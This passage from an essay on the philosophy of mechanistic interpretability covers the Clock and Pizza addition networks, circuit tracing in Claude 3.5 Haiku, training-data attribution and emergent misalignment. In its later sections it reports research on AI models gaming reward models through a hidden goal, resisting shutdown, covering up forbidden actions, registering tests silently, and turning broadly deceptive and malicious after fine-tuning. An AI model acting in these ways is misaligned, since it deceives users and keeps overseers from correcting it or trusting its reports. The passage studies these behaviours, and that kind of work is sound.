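He and colleagues answer this for their simpler network. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training. A frequency has an advantage if it starts strong and if the neuron's input and output weights are already nearly in step at that frequency. Its lead grows until it dominates the neuron. The random starting weights are thus a structuring cause of the particular mechanism the network ends up with.

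It is less clear why some networks use so few frequencies. The network studied by He and colleagues used all 11 that its modulus allows. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use far fewer when they have a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer, but say they don't know why. Nanda and colleagues also couldn't predict when a network would start to generalise.

### The Clock and the Pizza

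Small changes to the setup can also lead to a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the *Clock*. They trained networks with a modulus of 59 and found a second algorithm, the *Pizza*, in a network whose attention layer always weighted both numbers equally.

The Pizza also places numbers on circles, but it uses the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and all three midpoints are on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible sum has its own line, and the answer is the sum whose line is nearest the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

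This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which is on every line, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The scores reflect this:

*Clock: cos(A + B − C)*

*Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)*

The extra factor in the Pizza is zero for numbers that are opposite each other on a circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with one circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91 per cent right.

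To tell which algorithm the network with equal attention was using, the researchers isolated each of its three main circles and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for 75 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues then varied a setting between 0, for equal attention, and 1, for ordinary attention. Networks with a low setting mostly learned the Pizza and those with a high setting mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. They explain that the Clock has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which an attention layer can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which MLP neurons can easily compute. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy on the test pairs, so this is a case of multiple realisation that one can't detect from test results. There may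 be other algorithms, since only about a third of the one-layer networks they trained arranged numbers in circles.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number below 91 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, each leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. Frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar but less exact way. For the sum of 50 and 80, frequency 14 hardly separates the correct answer, 17, from 25 and 33, but frequency 35 counts heavily against 25, and frequency 52 against 33. They proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fit this prediction.

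An overlapping group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the supposed Clock and Pizza designs. In both of these, the MLP neurons received something close to a plain sum of the two numbers' positions, as in the Pizza. They found the same in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't arise naturally.

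If this also holds for Nanda and colleagues' network, their explanation needs a correction. They thought that two of the four parts of the attention layer did some of the multiplying, but according to the newer account, almost all of it happens in the MLP neurons. The results of ablating MLP activity would still hold, because they concern the neurons' outputs rather than their inputs.

Whether the Clock and Pizza networks share a mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. If the phenomenon is addition modulo 59, the abstract algorithm may describe both networks well enough. But the networks fail differently when damaged. With only one circle left, the Pizza network gets every sum wrong when the two numbers are certain distances apart, while the Clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on the distance. An explanation of those errors has to include details that the abstract algorithm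 leaves out.

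## Finding the components of behaviour in large language models

A large language model receives text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each run gives every possible next token a probability. Nanda and colleagues could check their explanation of addition on every pair of numbers their network would ever receive, but nobody can check an explanation of a large language model on every text it might continue. Researchers therefore look for the components of one behaviour at a time, such as completing a sentence about the capital of Texas.

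### Causes within a single run

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the explanations it seeks. These explanations are about the network itself, not the software around it. They refer to things that really exist in the network, and an experiment could prove them wrong. They are also *causal-mechanistic*, meaning they provide "a continuous causal chain from cause to effect".

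The causal chain starts with the text someone gives the model and ends with the model's output, so all of it happens within one run. The text is the triggering cause, and Craver and colleagues would count the events after it as components. Most philosophers of mechanisms would therefore call the result a constitutive explanation of the model's behaviour, even though it sounds etiological. Krickel would class it as an input-output explanation. Training comes before the chain begins, so a complete causal-mechanistic explanation of why a model answered "Austin" wouldn't explain how the model came to have the weights that produced this answer.

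Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that Varma and colleagues' account of grokking doesn't refer to real things in the network, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of circuit efficiency. A philosopher of mechanisms would instead set the account apart because it explains how a network came to generalise.

### What philosophers take from the study of mechanisms

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) start from Woodward's theory of causation. They warn against the "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of judging what a model can do from the fact that it predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. Both descriptions are true of every language model, so neither explains why one model can do something another can't. To find that out, researchers have to change parts of the network and see how its behaviour changes.

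Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, borrows a procedure from the philosopher William Bechtel and his co-authors. Scientists break a capacity down into operations, find the parts that perform them, and sometimes build a model from what they have learned. Rabiza's best example of the last step is a study of an image-recognition network by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They worked out how groups of neurons detect curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to do the same. The handmade curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. Building a model in this way tests the whole explanation at once, rather than one part of it as an ablation does.

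Rabiza concedes that explanations of this kind are only *mechanism sketches* by Craver's standard, because they leave out the hardware. This may be too large a concession, because the same weights would give practically the same answer on a different chip, so the chip doesn't help explain why a model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation must also match the network's activations at each layer, which they call *explanatory faithfulness*. Predicting the right outputs is not enough, because the network could produce them with a different algorithm. For example, the Clock algorithm would correctly predict the sums of a network that used the Pizza algorithm, and vice versa.

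Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that researchers have contrasted mechanisms with behaviour too sharply. Researchers have to study behaviour to know what needs explaining, and a model's mistakes in unusual cases can reveal which algorithm it uses. The damaged Pizza network's errors at certain distances are an example. Williams and colleagues also point out that "feature" can mean either something in the network, such as a pattern of activity, or what that pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

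### The four conditions in a network

Craver and colleagues developed matched interlevel experiments with worms, kidneys and bicycles in mind, so applying them to networks goes beyond what they wrote. But each condition has a close counterpart:

| Condition | In the worm | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| CR1i | Silence ALML and touch the head | Ablate a part and give the model the text |
| CR1e | Pass a current into ALML | Switch on an internal feature and see whether the output follows |
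| CR2\* | Record from ALML during a touch | Record the part's activations as the model processes the text |
| Matching | The same kind and range of firing throughout | Only activations that occur on ordinary texts |

Many studies stop at the third row. In *probing*, researchers train a separate program to read a property off a model's activations, such as whether a noun is plural. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word, and a model likewise may not use the property that a probe detects.

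Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they use a stricter test, which the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. An activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property. The first requirement corresponds to recording, the second to ablation, and the third to stimulation, since one can show misrepresentation by inserting the wrong information and observing that the model makes the corresponding mistake. Millière and Buckner add a requirement close to Matching, that the change in behaviour should not result merely from pushing the model away from anything that occurred in training.

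*Activation patching* meets that demand better than most methods. Millière and Buckner's example takes three runs:

1. The model gets the text "The capital of France is", and the researchers save its activations.
2. The model gets the same text with "Germany" in place of "France", and answers "Berlin".
3. The model gets the German text again, but the researchers replace the activations of one part with the ones they saved from the French run.

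If "Paris" becomes much more likely, the part carries information that the model uses to produce its answer. Researchers repeat the third run for many parts to find which ones affect the answer. The patched values come from a real run, so the part does take them naturally, but not while the rest of the network is processing a sentence about Germany.

Studying networks also avoids a problem with the original conditions. Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample depended on doing the three experiments in three different backgrounds. A researcher can run the same text through a network as often as they like, and nothing changes between runs except what they choose to change.

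### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

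To find out, they used *circuit tracing*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of many more units called *features*. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features.

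The researchers then drew an *attribution graph* for a particular text, which maps how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. These graphs can have millions of connections. Keeping only the most influential features typically made a graph ten times smaller but lost 20 per cent of the behaviour it accounted for.

The graph for the Dallas sentence contained both steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features activated features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time.

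The graph describes the substitute, so it provides only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for "capital", the features for naming a capital became less active and the Texas features hardly changed. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

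They also traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they ran the Dallas sentence again with the Texas features inhibited and the California features activated, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the Texas features are components of the mechanism. They are active when the model processes the text, and replacing them changes the answer in the way the hypothesis predicts. Strictly, the swap stimulates the California features, not the Texas ones, so it shows that Haiku gets from a state to its capital through features of this sort. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed stronger stimulation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into a mechanism that was working with a state.

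### What the substitute leaves out

The Dallas study is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism.

One reason is that the substitute is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested substitutes for a smaller model with 18 layers on a varied set of prompts. Running by itself, the best substitute had the same most likely next token as the model 50 per cent of the time. For any single text, the researchers can make the two agree exactly by adding the substitute's errors back in, but the two may still reach the answer by different mechanisms. In some graphs, the errors also hide everything of interest. When Haiku refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled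 words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, and these determine which earlier words the model draws on. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku can complete it with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the reason the model drew on that word, which is presumably that it came straight after "Aunt". The same gap makes the graph of little use for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph connects the answer "B" to the option marked B but doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945 as correct.

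The intervention experiments have weaknesses too. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations before a chosen layer at their changed values, so any effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on what happens to the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried each intervention at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. They predicted a change's effects fairly well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

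### When an ablation changes too little

A part can be a component even if ablating it does very little, because other parts may compensate, as one kidney does when the other is removed. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, while studying how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of its *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, copy the name "Mary" to the end. When the researchers ablated these heads, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads started copying the name.

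In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that ablating one attention layer can cause a later layer to compensate. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, so dropout alone can't explain it.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they had Haiku write a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When they inhibited the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". This ablation shows that the features matter if the phenomenon is writing the word "rabbit", but it seems to show that they don't if the phenomenon is producing a rhyme, because the line rhymes either way.

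A backup raises the opposite question of whether it was a component before anyone damaged the network. By causal betweenness, a head that copies nothing in an ordinary run is not a component of that run, though it helps explain why the model is hard to break. Researchers can keep backups from hiding a component by ablating all the candidates together, or by holding the other parts at their original values so that they can't respond.

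### When an intervention changes too much

Inhibiting a feature more strongly can also overcome backups, but it can push the feature's activation to a value it never takes in an ordinary run. In Ameisen and colleagues' substitute, a feature's activation is always zero or positive. Lindsey and colleagues inhibit a feature by setting its activation to a negative multiple of its original value, so their inhibition experiments fail Matching if Matching is applied strictly.

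This matters most for a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. The model aimed to score well with *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It gave the kinds of answer that, according to texts it had read, these programs wrongly score highly. For example, it would add a verse about the poem it had just written, or recommend chocolate for a soup. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent these supposed biases. When they inhibited the features, the probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. The share of answers to a question about law schools that went on to tell the user to call 911 fell from 42 per cent to 6 per cent.

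The chocolate answer is harder to interpret. In the graph, most of the support for "chocolate" came from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, and only a little from the features for the reward models' preferences. Yet pushing the preference features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that these features still influenced the answer.

They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show how much the features mattered. Suppose that "chocolate" leads "vegetables" by 3 points, and that the features contribute 1 of those points. Setting the features to zero would leave a lead of 2. Setting them to minus three times their original value would take away another 3 points and put "vegetables" ahead. The answer would change, even though removing the features' natural contribution would not have changed it.

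Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that patching a pattern of activity can also change a model's output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. A part patched in this way passes the stimulation test without being a component, much like φ in Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a more general worry in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They point out that many influential methods for interpreting networks, including probing and even causal analysis, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because the researchers had tested many places without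 correcting for the number of tests.

Changing a part of a random network changes its output, so the causal effects may be real. But the network can't name capitals, so its parts can't be components of a mechanism for naming them. As a precaution, researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and see whether the explanation looks any worse. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

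### Which parts?

All these tests require someone to choose the parts first. In 2016, the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objected that mechanists tell scientists to divide a system into the right parts without saying what makes a division right. Matched experiments don't solve this problem, because if ALML passes them, a "part" made up of ALML and a nearby gut cell probably does too.

The obvious parts of a language model are its neurons and attention heads, but a single neuron or head often serves several unrelated functions, so researchers turned to learned features. In a study that Rabiza describes, Anthropic researchers broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which people found much easier to interpret than the neurons.

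But researchers choose the number of features, and a different number gives different parts. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. The larger they made the substitute, the more specialised its features became. Sometimes a specialised feature also takes over some of a general feature's cases, which might leave a feature for "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". In the Dallas study, the researchers grouped "the Texas features" by hand. One of these features responds to texts about law and government in Texas, which have little to do with the question about Dallas.

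Cammarata, whose earlier work on curves Rabiza discusses, has recently argued for going back to neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents the working hypothesis that neurons seemed hopelessly mixed mainly because researchers had poor tools and studied badly designed networks. Some of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions turn out to be connected. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

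In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles", the unit of counting, have one main job and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable. The new figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weight is given to weak activity. There is some evidence that weak activity matters little. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports that Cammarata's company, Goodfire, found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent.

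The hypothesis could be right without neurons being the one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is such a set. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which are the real parts, and Williams and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a division that suits the purpose, such as controlling a model or detecting deception. On this view, finding more specialised features in a larger substitute isn't necessarily a failure.

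Ayonrinde and Jaburi, on the other hand, argue that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure. They also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on what that person already knows and wants to do. These claims are compatible if the ideal explanation is a complete account of what the network computes, and people need different summaries of it.

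Ylikoski's contrasts can help choose a summary. If the question is why Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", the whole group of Texas features is a sensible part, because replacing the group changes one answer into the other. Explaining why it chose one phrase about Texas law over another would need smaller parts. Not every division is acceptable, though. The explanation of the worm's retreat loses nothing if the gut cell is dropped from the pair, so ALML alone is the better part.

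### The difficulty of a complete account

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its focus. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prefers research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

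Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to this difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read a model's output may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. This requires finding the right activations in one run, a much smaller task than explaining the whole model.

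Nanda, who had explained the network that adds, and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* still defends the goal of full understanding and cites progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the network. One of its reasons is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

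Anthropic has had more success with translating activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention one. Lindsey's team now uses such tools for monitoring but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

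A description of this kind doesn't divide the model into parts, so it avoids Franklin-Hall's problem. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. The description is also a sort of recording, so even an accurate one shows only that the model registered the test. Researchers would have to change the activation it describes to learn whether that activation affected what the model did.

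## Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training

The sentence about Dallas triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, "Austin", but the structuring cause was the model's training. Language models are usually trained in at least two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts its weights using a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Someone who asks why a model gave an answer can therefore be asking about the prompt, the pretraining or the fine-tuning, and a change to any of them might have led to a different answer.

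Changing a prompt and observing the result is easy, but changing the training means training another model. Doing this for every document in a pretraining set would take far too much computing, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result without doing the training.

### What if the example had been absent?

*Training-data attribution* tries to identify the training examples responsible for an output. The basic question is what the model would have done without a particular example. This is Woodward's test, applied by changing the training data.

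An *influence function* estimates the answer from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula in essentially this form:

*I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

Here *z* is a training example, *q* is the output to be explained, and *L* is the model's loss. *∇L(z)* is a *gradient*, a list of how fast the loss on *z* rises as each weight increases. *∇L(q)* is the corresponding list for *q*. *H*, the *Hessian*, measures the curvature of the average training loss around the trained weights, which is how fast its gradient changes as the weights change.

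Multiplying *∇L(z)* by the inverse of the Hessian, *H⁻¹*, estimates the direction in which the weights would move without *z*. They would move farther where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply. Multiplying this list of movements by *∇L(q)* entry by entry and adding up the products (the meaning of the raised T) gives the change in the loss on *q*. Dividing that sum by the number of training examples estimates how much worse the model would do on *q* without *z*.

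Suppose a model has a single weight, which is its guess at a number. It trains on 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of half the squared error, and settles on their average, 3. Without the 6 it would have settled on 1.5. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula moves the weight by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the distance, because it calculates the effect of giving the example slightly less weight and scales that effect up proportionally to estimate the effect of removing it. With a thousand numbers, the estimated movement would be within about 0.1 per cent of the true one.

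The formula is even harder to apply to neural networks, because it assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Networks rarely train for that long, and their loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian for a billion weights also has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, nevertheless applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. One of the outputs they studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared short phrases with the refusal, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel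 in which a ship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew.

Grosse and colleagues warned that influence functions are a poor match for the effect of real retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) had found that they are a much better match for a quantity that concerns only small changes around the finished weights. Grosse and colleagues therefore expected the method to miss the formation of complex circuits and large rearrangements of a network. If so, the method would explain grokking poorly.

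### Checking an estimate by retraining

Researchers can test an attribution method by removing some training examples, retraining the model and comparing the result with the method's prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predicted this result very accurately by calculating influence through the entire training run instead of only at its end. They removed random sets of 1 per cent of the examples used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. Their predicted losses correlated at 0.97 with the retrained models' losses, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

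Ilyas and Engstrom achieved this partly by asking a narrower question. Networks trained on the same data can differ because they start from different random weights or receive the examples in a different order. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting weights and the order fixed, so their method predicts how *this* model would have turned out if trained on other data. Most methods predict what a newly trained model would do on average, which is probably what we need to set a policy about which data to use. But to explain one model's answer, we need a prediction about that model.

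The method takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate pass back through the training run for every output. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by measuring combinations of outputs in one pass and estimating the separate influences from them. The largest language model they tested had 92 million weights.

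Researchers can also check whether a method finds examples they already know to matter. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then examined facts that only the first model had learned. For each fact, they looked at the ten sentences that one leading method ranked as most influential. On average, only 19 per cent of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66 per cent mentioned just one.

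The method may not fully explain the low figure. Removing the supporting sentences reduced accuracy on 3,221 facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, so models seem to learn many facts from less direct evidence. Removal can also have side effects. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model may stop confusing Warsaw with other capitals and so correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic.

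Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found something similar by rerunning short stretches of the training of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They selected facts that the model had learned during a stretch and replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact. Accuracy on these facts fell, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the learning completely, but this meant replacing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents. The model may also have learned something from earlier stretches, which they did not change.

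In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, so that they could be certain which documents had taught each one, and tested how well several methods could find those documents. A method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of them when each fact had one document, but less than 10 per cent when each had fifty. Repetition is also a problem for the counterfactual question, as in the firing squad example, because removing any one of fifty documents that teach the same fact may make no difference.

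Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods calculate gradients. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the finished model gives to the correct token. When a model has learned a fact thoroughly, *p* is close to 1, so the words that taught the fact contribute little to the gradient. Removing this factor improved the methods. In a test on real facts, Yu and colleagues deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 40 per cent when TRAK's scores left out the factor, compared with 8 per cent when they included it.

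### Why matching text is not a cause

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo models. The system searches 3.2 billion documents for exact matches to parts of an answer in about four and a half seconds. For example, when a model wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system found documents containing those words.

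These matches don't show that the model got the sentence from one of the documents, and Liu and colleagues say explicitly that users should not interpret them as causes. In one of their examples, a model solving a competition problem worked out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the same line of arithmetic appears in its training data. The two lines could match simply because the arithmetic is correct. A model that had learned to do such calculations would have written the same line even if that document had never existed.

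The lack of a match is also weak evidence that a text had no influence, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it. If Grosse and colleagues' estimate is right, the scene with Hal made the refusal to shut down more likely, although the two share few words. A match is a reasonable place to start, but only a comparison with a model trained without the text, or a well-tested estimate of that comparison, can show that the text made a difference.

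### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python programming and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. In the unrelated conversations, the resulting model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that humans should be enslaved. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means that a model pursues harmful or unintended ends.

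Their controls make this good etiological evidence. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. In another control, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for an educational purpose. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this removed most of the effect. The effect therefore depends on both the flaws in the code and the assistant giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

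In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report how often four open models gave misaligned answers to eight of Betley and colleagues' questions. The rate was 17 to 35 per cent after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, but never above 0.5 per cent after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields.

The effect is less reliable than these figures suggest. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and another study in which the rate was well under 1 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Insecure code can be a structuring cause of broad misalignment, but this depends on the model and the rest of the set-up.

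### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied what changes inside the model. They first reproduced the effect with insecure code and bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance. They also produced it in a reasoning model by *reinforcement learning*, which scores each of the model's answers and doesn't give it examples of bad ones.

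Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features and compared them before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions and *steered* the model with each, which means adding the feature's pattern to the model's activations as it runs. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest of these responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

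Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from that persona suppressed their misalignment. These results correspond to stimulation and inhibition in matched interlevel experiments, and the rise in the feature's activity corresponds to recording. Together they are good evidence that the feature is a component of the mechanism for the misaligned answers.

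The Matching condition is harder to meet. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of steering so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, but a coherent answer can still come from activity that never occurs naturally. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, steering with one feature made Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misaligned in 62 per cent of its answers, whereas fine-tuning never got it above 35 per cent. The steering may have pushed the feature well beyond its usual range. In two of their models, the features best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it when steered the other way, so a feature that can produce bad answers may not be the one producing them in a particular model.

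### What each finding suggests doing

Wang and colleagues combined their results into a single explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers, such as insecure code, strengthens the malicious characters because they make those answers more likely. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to behave badly in general.

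This explanation has etiological and constitutive parts, and they suggest different remedies:

| Finding | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code causes broad misalignment and secure code doesn't | Etiological | Check the data before fine-tuning |
| An educational request removes most of the effect | Etiological | Change the requests that go with the data |
| Steering away from the toxic persona suppresses misalignment | Constitutive | Steer the model while it runs |
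| Further fine-tuning on good answers suppresses misalignment | Etiological | Train the model again |

Checking the data before training can prevent the problem, but deleting the insecure code won't fix a model already trained on it. Steering can help such a model without changing its weights, but only while someone keeps applying it.

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples to see how much bad data causes misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code the threshold was 75 per cent. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5 per cent bad data, when the model's answers still seemed fine. Developers who know about such a component can therefore use it to detect a problem with the data before it shows in the model's behaviour.

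Retraining seemed easy. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the insecure-code model to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. There are two reasons for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* found a similarly rapid recovery, but most of that recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when the prompt began with instructions about coding, the model was still misaligned on two of the eight questions.

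The later training changed which prompts trigger the behaviour but did not remove the capacity for it. A test that uses only ordinary prompts can't distinguish this outcome from one in which the capacity is gone.

### From the training to the mechanism

Betley and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code gives it more than a mechanism for writing insecure code. The persona features also suggest this, because they respond to a kind of character rather than to programming. The Clock and Pizza networks are a simpler example of why a mechanism can't be inferred from the learned task alone, since they learned the same sums but compute them differently.

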